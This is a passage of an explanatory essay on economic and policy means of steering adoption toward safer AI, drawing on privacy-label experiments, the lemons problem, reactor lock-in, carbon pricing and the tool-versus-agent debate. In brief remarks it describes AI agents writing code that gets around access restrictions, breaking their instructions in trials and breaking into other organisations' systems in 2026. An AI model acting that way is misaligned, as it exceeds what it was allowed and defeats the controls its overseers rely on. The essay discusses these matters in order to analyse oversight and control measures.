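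People who had used the AI when the chance of a leak was 30% bid 17.3 coins to avoid an average loss of 9 coins. Erlei and colleagues take the bids as a sign that developers might recover the cost of verified data security. Real customers would probably pay less, for several reasons.

Participants knew that the label reliably ruled out a leak. A label that only halved the chance of a leak, from 30% to 15%, would save a participant 4.5 coins on average instead of 9, and she would value it even less if she suspected that it was wrong. Erlei and colleagues call their result an upper bound and point to research that found mismatches between Apple's privacy labels and what the labelled apps did with data.

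The bids may also have had little to do with privacy. Participants in the control groups, who were bidding to escape a random charge, offered about as much as those who faced a leak. Bids could range from 0 to 30, so a participant who was unsure what to bid and picked the middle would have offered 15. After the researchers revealed whether a leak had occurred, participants whose data had leaked raised their bids by about 3 coins, while those who had lost the random draw didn't. Privacy therefore mattered somewhat, but much less than the full bids suggest.

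The stakes were also small, since fifteen coins were worth 30 cents, and any loss came within minutes. A real-life leak may cause trouble years later or never, which makes it easier to ignore. Erlei and colleagues mention field experiments in which many shoppers wouldn't pay a modest premium to a seller that protected their privacy better.

Experiments on labels for internet-connected devices, such as cameras and smart speakers, have been more encouraging. In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (2023), Pardis Emami-Naeini and colleagues had 180 participants make purchase decisions with real money at stake, and found they would pay a significant premium for better security and privacy. In 2020, Shane Johnson and colleagues found that British consumers were more likely to choose a device with a security label, though the choices were hypothetical.

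Camera buyers have a selfish reason to value security, because they don't want strangers watching them. They have less reason to care whether a criminal can use the camera to attack someone else. In 2016, the Mirai malware took over large numbers of cameras and other devices and used them to knock websites offline. The owner of a hijacked camera might never have noticed, because the camera could still work.

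### Why unobservable safety is hard to sell

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how good products can disappear from a market when buyers can't tell them from bad ones. His main example was used cars. Buyers will pay only a price that reflects the average quality of the cars for sale. Owners of sound cars won't sell at that price, so average quality falls and buyers offer even less.

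The same could happen with AI agents. Suppose half of the agents on sale come from careful developers and cost $65 a month to provide, because testing is expensive. The other half come from careless developers and cost $40. A buyer would pay $80 for a careful agent and $45 for a careless one, but they perform equally well in a demonstration. She'll therefore pay at most the average, $62.50, for an agent of unknown quality. Careful developers lose money at that price and leave the market. Buyers realise that only careless agents remain and pay $45. Buyers and careful developers would both gain from a sale at $72, but no buyer will pay that without proof that the agent is careful.

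Real markets for AI are not so bleak, because buyers can learn from trials, reviews and a developer's reputation. But these reveal little about harms that are rare, delayed or hidden, such as a data leak that affects one user in a thousand. A careful developer can spend a lot on preventing such harms and have only an accident-free record to show customers, which careless competitors usually have too.

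An independent audit can give buyers the missing proof if careless developers seldom pass it. Suppose an audit adds $5 a month to the cost of each agent, so that a careful one costs $70. If every careful agent and half of the careless ones pass, two-thirds of the certified agents are careful. Buyers will then pay about $68 for a certified agent, which is too little to keep careful developers in business. If only a fifth of the careless agents pass, buyers will pay about $74, and careful developers can survive. A lax audit can therefore be worse than none, because everybody pays for it and the safer product still leaves the market.

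### Labels and harm to other people

Even a perfect audit informs buyers without giving them a motive to choose safer AI. The bookkeeper who chose between an agent and an assistant already knew what each would cost her. The agent was worth $30 a year more to her, although its expected harm to other people was $600 higher. If a label showed her these figures and she cared only about her own money, she would still buy the agent.

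The label might work if she cares about other people at all. To give up $30 to spare others $600, she needs to value a dollar of harm to them at only 5 cents. Many people probably care at least that much, and some of those who deleted ChatGPT over autonomous weapons may be examples. But if the agent were worth $200 a year more to her than the assistant, she would have to value a dollar of harm to others at 33 cents. A label is most likely to reduce harm to others when the safer product is nearly as good as the riskier one.

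A label can also help people the product might harm, if they do business with its user. The bookkeeper's clients could ask which product she uses and refuse to hire her if it is the agent. Losing them would cost her far more than $30, so she might switch even if she cared only about her own losses. Her clients' suppliers may also lose money when the agent pays the wrong account, but they can't put the same pressure on her because they don't choose the bookkeeper. Unless a law requires audits or makes her insure against their losses, they are protected only if she cares about them or her clients are cautious.

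## Has steering adoption made other technologies safer or cleaner?

Governments and large buyers have changed which technologies other industries build, but the results have not always been safer or cleaner. The US Navy's choice of submarine reactor shaped civilian nuclear power for decades, though nobody has shown that the choice made reactors safer. Higher fuel prices led carmakers to patent more clean technology. When fear of a nuclear accident led Germany to close reactors, power companies burned more coal, which probably did more harm than the closures prevented.

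### How an early lead can become permanent

Some technologies become more valuable as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns to adoption. Manufacturers learn to build them more cheaply, engineers learn to repair them, and suppliers make parts that fit. Early adoption can then produce *lock-in*, where a technology persists because it has become cheaper or better supported, even if an alternative might have been better.

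Suppose technology A is worth 10 to a buyer, plus 1 for each earlier adopter. Technology B is worth 8, plus 2 for each earlier adopter. The table shows what each technology would be worth to the next buyer if all earlier buyers had chosen it.

| Earlier adopters | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 1 | 11 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 13 | 14 |
| 4 | 14 | 16 |
| 5 | 15 | 18 |

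The first buyer chooses A because it is worth 10 and B is worth 8. For the second buyer, A is worth 11 and B is still worth 8, so she chooses A too. After five people have chosen A, it is worth 15 to the next buyer. B would have been worth 18 if all five had chosen it, but it is still worth only 8 because nobody did.

None of the five made a mistake. Together they got 60 from A, the same as they would have got from B. The later buyers lose, because ten people who adopt A get 145 in total, compared with 170 from B.

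Steering costs much less if it starts early. At the start, a government could pay the first buyer slightly more than 2 and the second a token amount, and everyone after them would adopt B without being paid. If the government waited until five people had adopted A, it would have to pay the next four buyers slightly more than 7, 5, 3 and 1, for a total of about 16, or about eight times as much.

### How the Navy gave one reactor a head start

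*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) argues that this kind of lock-in explains why most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors. These use ordinary water to carry heat away from the fuel and to slow neutrons so that they split more atoms. Some other designs slow neutrons with graphite or heavy water, which contains a rarer form of hydrogen, and some use gas or liquid metal to carry heat away.

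In the early 1950s the US Navy needed a reactor that would fit inside a submarine. According to What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Development History*, neutrons travel only a fifth as far in water as in graphite, so a water reactor could be very compact, and naval engineers were already familiar with water systems. The Navy also tried a reactor cooled by liquid sodium in the submarine USS Seawolf. John Lindberg, writing in Nuclear Engineering International, says the sodium reactor had better characteristics on paper but was less reliable.

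The Navy's work then led to the first American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania. Hyman Rickover, who ran the naval programme, had his team adapt a reactor designed for the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise, as Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design* recounts. The Atomic Energy Commission, the government agency responsible for nuclear power, had wanted to do more research before building the station. By the end of 1960, the Navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building another 33, while Westinghouse and General Electric, which had experience of light water, had finished or begun eight power reactors in the United States and Europe.

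The two companies offered electricity firms a fixed price and covered any unforeseen construction costs. In 1963 General Electric promised that a plant at Oyster Creek would produce power for 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, 60% less than the Atomic Energy Commission had quoted a year earlier. American firms ordered 13 power stations between 1962 and 1965.

Cowan cites an estimate that completing the first plant lowered the cost of future ones by 12%, and that completing the second lowered it by another 4%. But many buyers ordered light-water reactors because they expected them to improve. In 1968, the largest one with at least a year of operation had a capacity of 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was to have 926. European governments took the American orders as evidence that light-water reactors were good, and American firms drew the same conclusion when Europeans gave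 up their own gas-cooled designs, although neither side had much experience of large plants.

The Navy's influence shows that an early buyer with a large budget can decide what an industry builds. The Navy was not trying to choose a reactor for civilian power stations, let alone the safest one. For anyone who wants to steer a technology toward safety, this is encouraging only if the buyer cares about safety and can recognise it.

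### Were the other reactors better?

Cowan says that experts considered light water reactors inferior to other technologies. *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) says that light water blocked designs that were safer and cheaper. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* also argues that dependence on light water kept engineers from developing a safer reactor, even after severe accidents.

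Heavy-water reactors had performed better on average in operating records up to 1987, which gave Cowan some support. But he notes that this comparison doesn't account for differences in regulation between countries. When he averaged the results within each country first, light water looked much better, mainly because of excellent performance in Belgium and Sweden, though heavy water was still ahead. Canada built most of the heavy-water reactors, so some of their advantage may have come from good Canadian management.

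The case on safety is weaker still. A light-water reactor's fuel stays hot after the chain reaction stops, so it can melt if the cooling fails, as it did at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011. Some gas-cooled designs can lose this heat without pumps, but other alternatives have dangers of their own. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl used graphite to slow its neutrons, and the liquid sodium that cools some reactors burns when it leaks into air. No rival has operated on anything like the scale of light water, so we can't compare their accident rates with confidence. *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development* offers a less troubling explanation for light water's success, which is that government demonstration projects weeded out options that proved too difficult, less safe or uneconomic.

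The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object to stories like Cowan's. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they disputed the popular claim that typists are stuck with an inferior keyboard, and they later extended their argument to lock-in more broadly. They accept that early events can affect which technology wins. But they argue that adopting a technology that looks inferior in hindsight was a mistake only if people could have known about a better one at the time and switching to it would have been worth the cost.

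Light water was a reasonable choice by that standard. Cowan cites Theodore Stern's 1954 summary of studies that predicted the cost of electricity from several reactor designs. The cheapest was a type of light-water reactor, at 0.64 cents per kilowatt-hour. A fast breeder, which produces new fuel as it runs, came next at 0.65 cents, and a sodium-cooled graphite reactor was the most expensive at 1.03 cents. Stern thought that even the gap between the cheapest and the most expensive might be within the margin of uncertainty.

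Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that markets can escape a bad choice. In the example with A and B, a company that owned B could give the first buyers a discount of just over 2, then raise its price once B was worth more than A. If B is better in the long run, its owner has a reason to do this. This works only if someone owns B, knows how much it will improve, and can afford to wait for the profit.

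Their argument is least convincing for safety. Suppose B's advantage was that it rarely harmed people living near a power station. An electricity company would then have as little financial reason to pay for B as the bookkeeper had to choose the assistant. Unless the law made the company pay for accidents, B's owner could never recover the money it lost on early discounts. A safer technology can therefore lose even in a market where companies are good at spotting better products.

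Cowan's history is good evidence that an early lead shaped the reactor industry, but weak evidence that the world would have been safer with a different design. A government that wants to favour a safer technology early, when that is easiest, will usually know as little about the alternatives as the Atomic Energy Commission did.

### How carmakers responded to fuel prices

The best statistical evidence that demand can redirect an industry comes from cars. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues studied patents from 80 countries over several decades. They classed patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as "clean" and those for internal combustion engines as "dirty". To exclude trivial inventions, they counted only those with patent applications in the United States, Europe and Japan, and they counted each invention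 once.

They wanted to know whether companies invent different things when fuel becomes more expensive. Comparing one year with the next would not answer this, because fuel prices often rise at the same time as other things change, such as public concern about the climate. Instead they used the fact that carmakers sell in different countries, where taxes make fuel prices rise at different rates. David Hémous, one of the researchers, describes the method in lecture slides. Each company's fuel price was an average over countries:

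company's fuel price = (weight of country 1 × price in country 1) + (weight of country 2 × price in country 2) + …

The weights were based on where the company had taken out patents before the study period, adjusted for the size of each economy. Hémous (2024) explains in *Green Innovation* that this patent history served as a rough guide to where the company sold its cars.

For example, suppose one carmaker has a weight of 80% on Germany and 20% on the United States, and another has the reverse. If fuel prices rise by 20% in Germany and 5% in the United States, the first carmaker faces a rise of 17% and the second a rise of 8%. If the first then increases its clean patents more than the second, the 9-point difference in fuel price rises is a likely reason. Since the weights are from before the study, a company that was already planning electric cars couldn't have changed them by moving into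 countries with expensive fuel.

When its fuel price was 10% higher, a company filed about 10% more clean patents and about 6% fewer dirty ones. Hémous separates the dirty patents into those for ordinary engine technology, which fell by about 8%, and those for making combustion engines more efficient, which rose by less than 3%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

Other policies could explain part of this result. A government that raises fuel taxes may also subsidise electric cars or tighten emission standards, and companies that sell there would respond to all of these. The researchers repeated the analysis with fuel taxes in place of fuel prices, which helps rule out the effects of oil markets but not those of the other policies.

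Drivers pay the fuel tax, but carmakers changed their research in response to it, presumably because they expected drivers to want cars that used less fuel. Supporters of steering hope AI developers will respond in a similar way.

The study also measured path dependence, the tendency of past choices to shape later ones. A company with 10% more dirty patents filed about 5% more new dirty ones, and a company with 10% more clean patents filed about 3% more new clean ones. As in the example with A and B, knowledge of combustion engines made further work on them more attractive. Companies also learned from others, so a carmaker whose engineers worked in a country with many clean patents tended to file more clean ones.

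Aghion and colleagues then simulated higher fuel prices and found that a rise of about 40% from the 2005 level would let the accumulated stock of clean patents overtake the dirty stock in about 15 years. It would take this long because dirty patents would still be well ahead at first. For example, in an industry that files 100 clean patents and 300 dirty ones a year, the measured responses imply that a 40% rise would change these to roughly 139 and 248 in the first year. The extra clean patents would then lead to more clean patents later, and the gap would close.

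A 40% rise is a very large tax. With petrol at $1.50 a litre, it adds 60 cents a litre, or about $260 per tonne of carbon dioxide, several times what most governments charge. The simulation also assumes that carmakers would respond to such a large rise the same way they had responded to smaller ones.

The study also measured patents rather than emissions, so it is strong evidence that developers follow demand, but it doesn't show how much pollution the shift prevented. Companies patent many things they never sell, and how clean an electric car is depends on the power stations that charge it.

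### Germany's exit from nuclear power

In Germany, people's fears changed which technology the country used to generate electricity. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. About 250,000 Germans protested against nuclear power in the following weeks. The government took eight older reactors offline almost at once, and by May it had decided to close all seventeen by 2022. The last three closed in April 2023.

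The Fukushima accident gave people a reason to reconsider how dangerous German reactors already were, though it didn't make them more dangerous. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, saw the reactor closures as a good opportunity for research because they came from a change in perceived risk rather than in the economics of nuclear power.

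To find out what replaced the ten reactors that closed by 2017, the researchers trained a computer model on hourly records of demand, weather, fuel prices and power plants' output. They used it to predict how much each plant would have produced in every hour with and without the closures. Power companies usually run the plants with the lowest running costs first. A nuclear plant costs only about $10 per megawatt-hour to run, less than any plant that burns coal or gas, so without the reactors, companies had to run more of the expensive plants.

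| Source | Average change in electricity supply caused by the closures, per year |
|---|---|
| Nuclear | −53.2 TWh |
| Hard coal | +28.5 TWh |
| Net imports | +10.2 TWh |
| Natural gas | +8.3 TWh |
| Other plants, mostly burning lignite (brown coal) | about +6 TWh |

The researchers estimated that air pollution from the extra coal and gas caused more than 1,100 deaths a year. They put the total cost of the closures at $12 billion a year, including $8.7 billion for these deaths and $1.8 billion for climate damage. The peer-reviewed version, *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis 2022), gives a lower cost of €3–8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. The estimate of 1,100 deaths comes from the earlier version, so it is best treated as a rough guide.

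Other estimates also link nuclear closures to early deaths. WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) estimates that the phase-out had caused 24,000 early deaths by March 2026, or about 1,600 a year. WePlanet campaigns for nuclear power, and its estimate hasn't been peer reviewed. S&P Global's *Total US nuclear shutdown would increase air pollution mortality* (2023) reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of California, Davis modelled the closure of every American nuclear plant and found that it could cause 5,200 extra deaths a year from air pollution.

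### Objections to the German estimates

Comparing Germany's electricity production in 2010 and 2017 can't show the effect of closing reactors, because that requires knowing what would have happened if they had stayed open. A defender of the closures could point out that coal plants produced about as much electricity in 2017 as in 2010, while Germany more than doubled its renewable capacity and its net electricity exports rose from 3.5 to 33.5 TWh. But if the reactors had stayed open, the same wind and solar plants could have replaced coal instead.

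The objection is stronger if Germany built some of those wind and solar plants because it was closing reactors. After deciding on the closures, the government raised its target for renewables' share of electricity in 2020 from 30% to 35%. Jarvis and colleagues therefore tested a case in which renewables would have produced 30 TWh less in 2017 without the closures. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) reports that coal and imports still replaced most of the lost nuclear power after allowing for faster investment in renewables. The closures would have had to bring about much more than 30 TWh of renewable power to cancel the extra coal and gas entirely. The anti-nuclear movement may have done more for renewables over several decades than the test allows, but nobody can measure this from records that start in 2010.

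Another objection is that the closures may have done less damage to the climate than the estimate implies. Germany's power plants are part of a European scheme that caps total carbon emissions, so extra emissions from German coal may have forced companies elsewhere to emit less. This wouldn't change the main result, because the cap doesn't cover the pollutants that cause most of the deaths.

The money figures also depend on the value placed on a life, which was $7.9 million in the 2019 version. Halving that value would cut the annual cost by more than $4 billion. But the number of deaths would stay the same, and it would still have to be compared with the number the closures prevented.

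The most difficult objection is that nobody knows exactly how likely a nuclear disaster is. As a rough calculation, suppose a major accident in Germany would cost €500 billion. The world's power reactors have run for a total of about 20,000 years and have had two disasters on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or one per 10,000 years of operation. At that rate, closing ten reactors would prevent an expected loss of €0.5 billion a year, a sixth of the lowest published estimate of what the closures cost. Someone could still reasonably support closing them if they thought the German reactors were six times as dangerous as the world average, or if they minded a sudden catastrophe six times as much as the same losses spread over many years. For the highest cost estimate, the factor would have to be sixteen.

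Germans supported the closures anyway, with 81% in favour in a 2015 survey. Deschenes suggests that a nuclear accident is easy to picture, especially for people who remember Chernobyl, while it's hard to link a death from air pollution to any particular power station. People may also not have known about the harm to health.

The Fukushima accident didn't lead Germany to build safer reactors. Lindberg expects that a loss of confidence in light-water reactors would end nuclear power altogether rather than lead buyers to switch to other designs. Customers who lose confidence in AI agents may likewise go back to what they used before, and someone would need to check how much harm that does.

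### When steering works, and whether AI qualifies

Of the three cases, only the rise in fuel prices moved an industry in the direction a government would have wanted. Comparing it with the other two suggests four conditions for success, though three cases are too few to prove that each is necessary.

The first is a harm that someone can measure. Every litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, whoever burns it, so a fuel tax charges drivers roughly in proportion to the damage they do to the climate. In Germany, researchers could estimate deaths from coal, but only years after the government had acted on a fear that was much harder to quantify. Most harms from AI are also harder to measure than carbon dioxide from petrol. A company can count the emails its agent sends, but most do no damage, while one might reveal a client's secrets. Testers can usefully count how often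 an agent breaks its instructions in a trial, but in a real company the agent may meet situations they didn't think of.

Steering adoption also requires a usable substitute that does less harm. Carmakers could turn to electric motors. German power companies could replace nuclear power with coal, but coal does more harm. If the government had closed coal plants first and kept its reactors until renewables could replace them, the same enthusiasm for clean energy could have saved lives. Some uses of AI have plausible substitutes, such as a tool that drafts emails for staff to send instead of sending them itself, but it isn't obvious that all of them do.

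Acting early is cheaper, as the example with A and B showed. In AI, how much time a government has left depends on which switch it wants. Many people already use several chatbots, so no developer has locked them in. Switching from one kind of AI to another is harder than switching developers. A company that has dismissed the employees who used to approve its emails can replace its agent with a rival's in a week, but to return to AI that only drafts emails, it would have to hire people again. Programmers already use agents widely, but in early 2026 agents were still rare in most other work, so governments probably have more time outside software.

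Finally, the incentive has to last. A carmaker needs years to develop a new engine, and it won't start if it expects fuel to be cheap again by the time it finishes. Investors could not easily rely on German nuclear policy. One government planned to close all reactors by 2022, and a later one extended some of them into the 2030s, then reversed itself within months of Fukushima. So far, AI developers have faced little steady pressure from customers. The surge of deletions during the ChatGPT boycott ended within weeks, too soon to make redesigning a product worthwhile.

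AI developers release new models much more often than carmakers release new engines, so they might respond to an incentive sooner. But a rule or subsidy for one design could be out of date before it had any effect. The fuel tax avoided this problem because it rewarded any car that used less fuel, including designs nobody had invented yet.

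## Could safer kinds of AI replace riskier ones?

Safer kinds of AI could probably replace riskier ones wherever a person can check the important steps without losing most of the time that AI saves. Safer kinds are poor substitutes where the benefit comes from acting very fast or from working for hours with nobody watching. Few studies directly compare the two on the same work, so most of the evidence is arguments, historical examples and interviews with developers.

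### Changing the order of inventions

*Differential technology development* means speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to technologies that increase it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which considers how the risks of advanced AI depend on which other technologies arrive first. He has also conjectured that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide, unless science more or less stops. If he is right, a ban can only delay a dangerous invention, but the order in which inventions arrive can still matter a great deal. For example, Sandberg writes in *Differential Technology Development* that he sees no strong reason why people couldn't have invented vaccines before long sea voyages began, which would have prevented huge epidemics in the Americas.

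Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into advice for governments and research funders. They suggest delaying technologies that increase risk and advancing three kinds that reduce it. Safety technologies modify the risky technology, as carbon capture does for a coal plant. Defensive technologies reduce the harm from the risky technology without changing it, as a vaccine would if an engineered virus escaped from a laboratory. Substitute technologies provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace coal plants.

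Safety technologies, defensive technologies and substitutes could all reduce the risks from an AI agent that answers customers' emails. A filter that blocks messages containing other customers' data would be a safety technology. Software that lets customers check a company's claims against its published policies would be a defensive technology. A tool that drafts replies for staff to send would be a substitute for the agent.

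Solar power shows that a substitute can start out far too expensive and still succeed. According to Sandberg, the price of a solar module falls by about 20% each time the total number shipped doubles, so after ten doublings a module costs about 11% of its original price. Early buyers therefore made solar power cheaper for later ones, through the same process that can produce lock-in.

Sandberg doubts that substitutes will do as much for AI. He thinks the approach works best when a technology has direct, predictable effects, and less well for general-purpose technologies. For AI, he puts more hope in research on giving powerful systems harmless goals, which is a safety technology. He argues that limiting what AI may do would rule out many of its most valuable uses, such as self-driving cars and answering open-ended questions. Self-driving cars support his argument, because a car that only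 advises its driver can't replace one that drives itself. Answering open-ended questions is a weak example, since a chatbot can do that without being able to act on its answers.

### What the main proposals would remove

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed replacing one system that can do everything with many specialised AI services. In the version Matteucci and colleagues describe, a highly automated research process trains whatever models people need, such as one that predicts protein structures and another that drives a car. A company that wanted its emails answered would buy a service for that job, which could not write software or move money.

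The research process would be more general and autonomous than any of its products, though Matteucci and colleagues point out that it would be at least one step removed from the outside world. That would move some of the danger from customers' offices to developers' laboratories, where outsiders are less likely to notice it. Drexler doesn't dismiss worries about agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him saying that "their importance is assumed, not debated".

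In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that developers should not build systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. He considers systems with only one of these features the least problematic. For example, a bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very intelligent, and AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, is highly intelligent only at that game. Systems with two of the features are more useful and more dangerous, and he would allow them with careful management.

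Aguirre also wants any autonomous system to come with a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a good reason to believe it. Engineers in other safety-critical industries already publish such figures. For software, the most convincing reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the program down. Programmers can prove simple properties of short programs today, but doing the same for a large AI model is a distant goal.

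In 2025 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues proposed an AI without agency. "Scientist AI" would have no goals of its own and take no actions. One part would form theories to explain what it observes, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. A drug company could ask how likely a molecule is to damage the liver, and its chemists would decide what to do next. Bengio also suggests having Scientist AI estimate how likely an agent's planned action is to cause harm, and blocking the action if the probability is too high. In that role it would be a safeguard rather than a substitute, because the company would still be using an agent.

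The 2025 proposal was a research plan, so it couldn't show how useful such a system would be. The safer products already on sale to companies are much more modest. Zendesk's drafting assistant, for example, is probably built on the same kind of model that many agents use, and differs mainly in what it may do without an employee involved.

Mitchell and colleagues accept most agents but oppose those that can write and run their own code beyond limits people have set. With less autonomous agents, developers write the functions the agent can use, so they can stop it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code might find a way around that restriction. As a warning, they describe a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people checked other warning systems and realised the alarm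 was false.

Mitchell and colleagues say they find no clear benefit in full autonomy, but their analysis suggests that more autonomy can make agents more helpful and efficient. Their proposal also comes late for programmers, who already use agents that write and run code. For those agents, the practical question is how strictly the code's access is limited.

### The cost of choosing the safer system

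Matteucci and colleagues also compare ways of making AI safer with ways of cutting emissions from power generation. They liken capturing carbon from coal plants to solving the alignment problem, which means making powerful AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. Using less electricity is like capping how capable AI may become, and building low-carbon plants is like building AI with little agency. They think a sensible climate policy would do all three, and they examine how governments could pursue AI with little agency.

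The comparison with electricity makes substitution look easier than it is. A kettle works equally well on wind or coal power, but an AI that only drafts emails doesn't do the same job as one that also sends them, because an employee still has to read and send each draft.

The *safety tax* is the performance, time or money that a user gives up by choosing a safer system over a riskier one. For the bookkeeper who could choose between an agent worth $500 a year and an assistant worth $420, the tax was $80 a year before counting either product's mistakes. A lower tax makes the safer product a better alternative, which reduces the amount of risk worth accepting to use the agent.

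The tax can rise as AI improves, even if the safer product improves too. For example, an employee might need two minutes to check a piece of work, however quickly the AI produced it.

| Time the AI needs | Total time with a check | Extra time because of the check |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 10 minutes | 25% |
| 2 minutes | 4 minutes | 100% |
| 30 seconds | 2 minutes 30 seconds | 400% |

With the check, the work gets done four times as fast as before, but without it the agent is sixteen times as fast, so a company that insists on checking falls further behind a competitor that doesn't.

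### Why tools may lose to agents

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that this pressure will lead people to choose agents over tools. The argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process can speed up when one of its steps can't:

maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of the time taken by the step that can't speed up)

If a person's review takes half the time a trading firm needs for each trade, better software can at most double the firm's speed. A rival that removes the reviewer has no such limit. Gwern thinks this is why high-frequency traders keep so few people involved, and why it can be hard for anyone to step in when something goes wrong. In 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour.

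A human reviewer can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of a computer. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mainly by preparing opening moves before the game.

These examples are good evidence that constant supervision fails in fast, narrow work. They are weaker evidence that general agents will outcompete safer kinds of AI, because trading and chess programs each do only one thing. Aguirre's proposal would allow both, with safeguards, since they are autonomous and skilled but not general.

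Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because choosing what to do helps a system learn. Some data are more informative than others, so a system that picks its own examples and experiments can learn more from fewer of them. Similarly, medical researchers who examine a trial's results as they come in can sometimes stop after treating a fraction of the patients they would otherwise need. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent that has learned when acting doesn't help can limit itself to answering questions, as the tool does.

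But many of the choices Gwern describes happen inside the computer, such as which part of an image to examine, how long to work on a problem and which examples to train on. A chatbot can make choices like these and still only give its user answers. Tool AIs are at the greatest disadvantage when they need new information from the world. An AI that designs chemistry experiments will learn more slowly if it has to wait for a person to run each one.

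The proof also compares what the two systems can do without counting the losses from their mistakes. An agent that can pay suppliers could pay the wrong one. A company that had to cover all the resulting losses might prefer the tool, even if the agent was more capable. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the spread of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that developers are trying to build agents because their users want them.

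### How much of the benefit needs an agent?

Aguirre replies that people would lose "surprisingly little" by giving up systems that are autonomous, general and highly intelligent. He says we already have physicists and medical researchers, so we can give them better tools instead of building artificial physicists and researchers. AlphaFold supports his case. It only predicts protein structures, yet biologists around the world use it, and two of its developers shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

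More broadly, Matteucci and colleagues expect that AI with little agency could speed up progress on any task where people working together have already made some. Their examples include finding drugs, diagnosing diseases, developing fusion power and producing food.

Neither argument shows how large the loss would be. AlphaFold had unusually favourable conditions because its developers could train and test it on the many protein structures that biologists had already worked out. A company that wants to know why its sales are falling has no such set of correct answers. An AI that speeds up a task may also speed it up much less than an agent would.

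Aguirre concedes that cures for diseases would arrive later, but argues that waiting would do little harm because almost everyone would still benefit once developers could build the more powerful systems safely. That is too optimistic if the wait is long. Around 60 million people die each year, and those who die during a ten-year delay get nothing from a cure that arrives at its end. The delay could still be worthwhile if it prevented a large enough risk of catastrophe.

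He also expects today's human institutions to be able to manage tool AI only while it remains about as powerful as the best systems of 2025, when he was writing. The best systems have become much more capable since then.

### Keeping control without approving every action

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, agree with Gwern that constant supervision usually fails. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that if a person has to approve every action, she will either start approving without looking or lose out to a less safe competitor. The programmers who approved 97% of Claude Code's requests may have been approving without looking, though most of those requests were probably harmless.

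But Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control of AI in other ways. A company can audit a system before using it and monitor it afterwards. It can give the system access only to the files and tools it needs, make its actions reversible, and install a "circuit breaker" that stops it when it crosses a set limit. An email agent might answer routine questions on its own, pass complaints to an employee, and shut down if it sends ten times as many messages as usual.

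Such controls can make the safety tax much smaller. Suppose the agent spends 30 seconds on each email and passes 5% of its emails to an employee, who takes two minutes to check each one. The checks then add an average of six seconds per email, or 20%, compared with 400% if the employee checked them all. But the saving is worthwhile only if the agent passes on the harmful emails. If half of those are among the 95% that nobody reads, half of the harm remains.

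Narayanan and Kapoor also think few real tasks require superhuman speed. Where one does, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers can automate the fast parts and leave people in charge of the whole plant. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to favour this kind of control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to make business sense. Among self-driving car companies, for example, Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, while Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind after regulators revoked its licence.

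This evidence doesn't carry over easily to office software. A car crash happens in public, and a regulator can take a company's cars off the road. If an AI agent sends a client's file to the wrong person, there may be no public incident to investigate. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies often neglect safety when the harm falls on other people, and they want regulation to correct this. They also leave out military AI, and their optimism depends on AI not becoming much more capable than people who work with it. The agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 show that limits on access can fail.

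The faster companies adopt agents, the less time they have to develop these controls. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric power for almost 40 years, until owners redesigned their buildings and jobs around it. They also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, although it assisted with at most 3.5% of working hours.

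Those figures are more than two years old and cover all generative AI, not just agents. By early 2026, agents had spread widely only among programmers. Programming suits agents unusually well because a programmer can test the code and restore an earlier version if it fails, so their fast adoption there is weak evidence that they will soon replace supervised tools in accounting or law.

Growth in agent use doesn't prove that agents are replacing tools. A company might use agents to answer messages it used to ignore while its staff still approve replies drafted by AI tools for important customers. To show that agents were replacing tools, the company would need records of staff approving fewer drafts for the same kinds of customers.

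### What developers gave up to make agents safer

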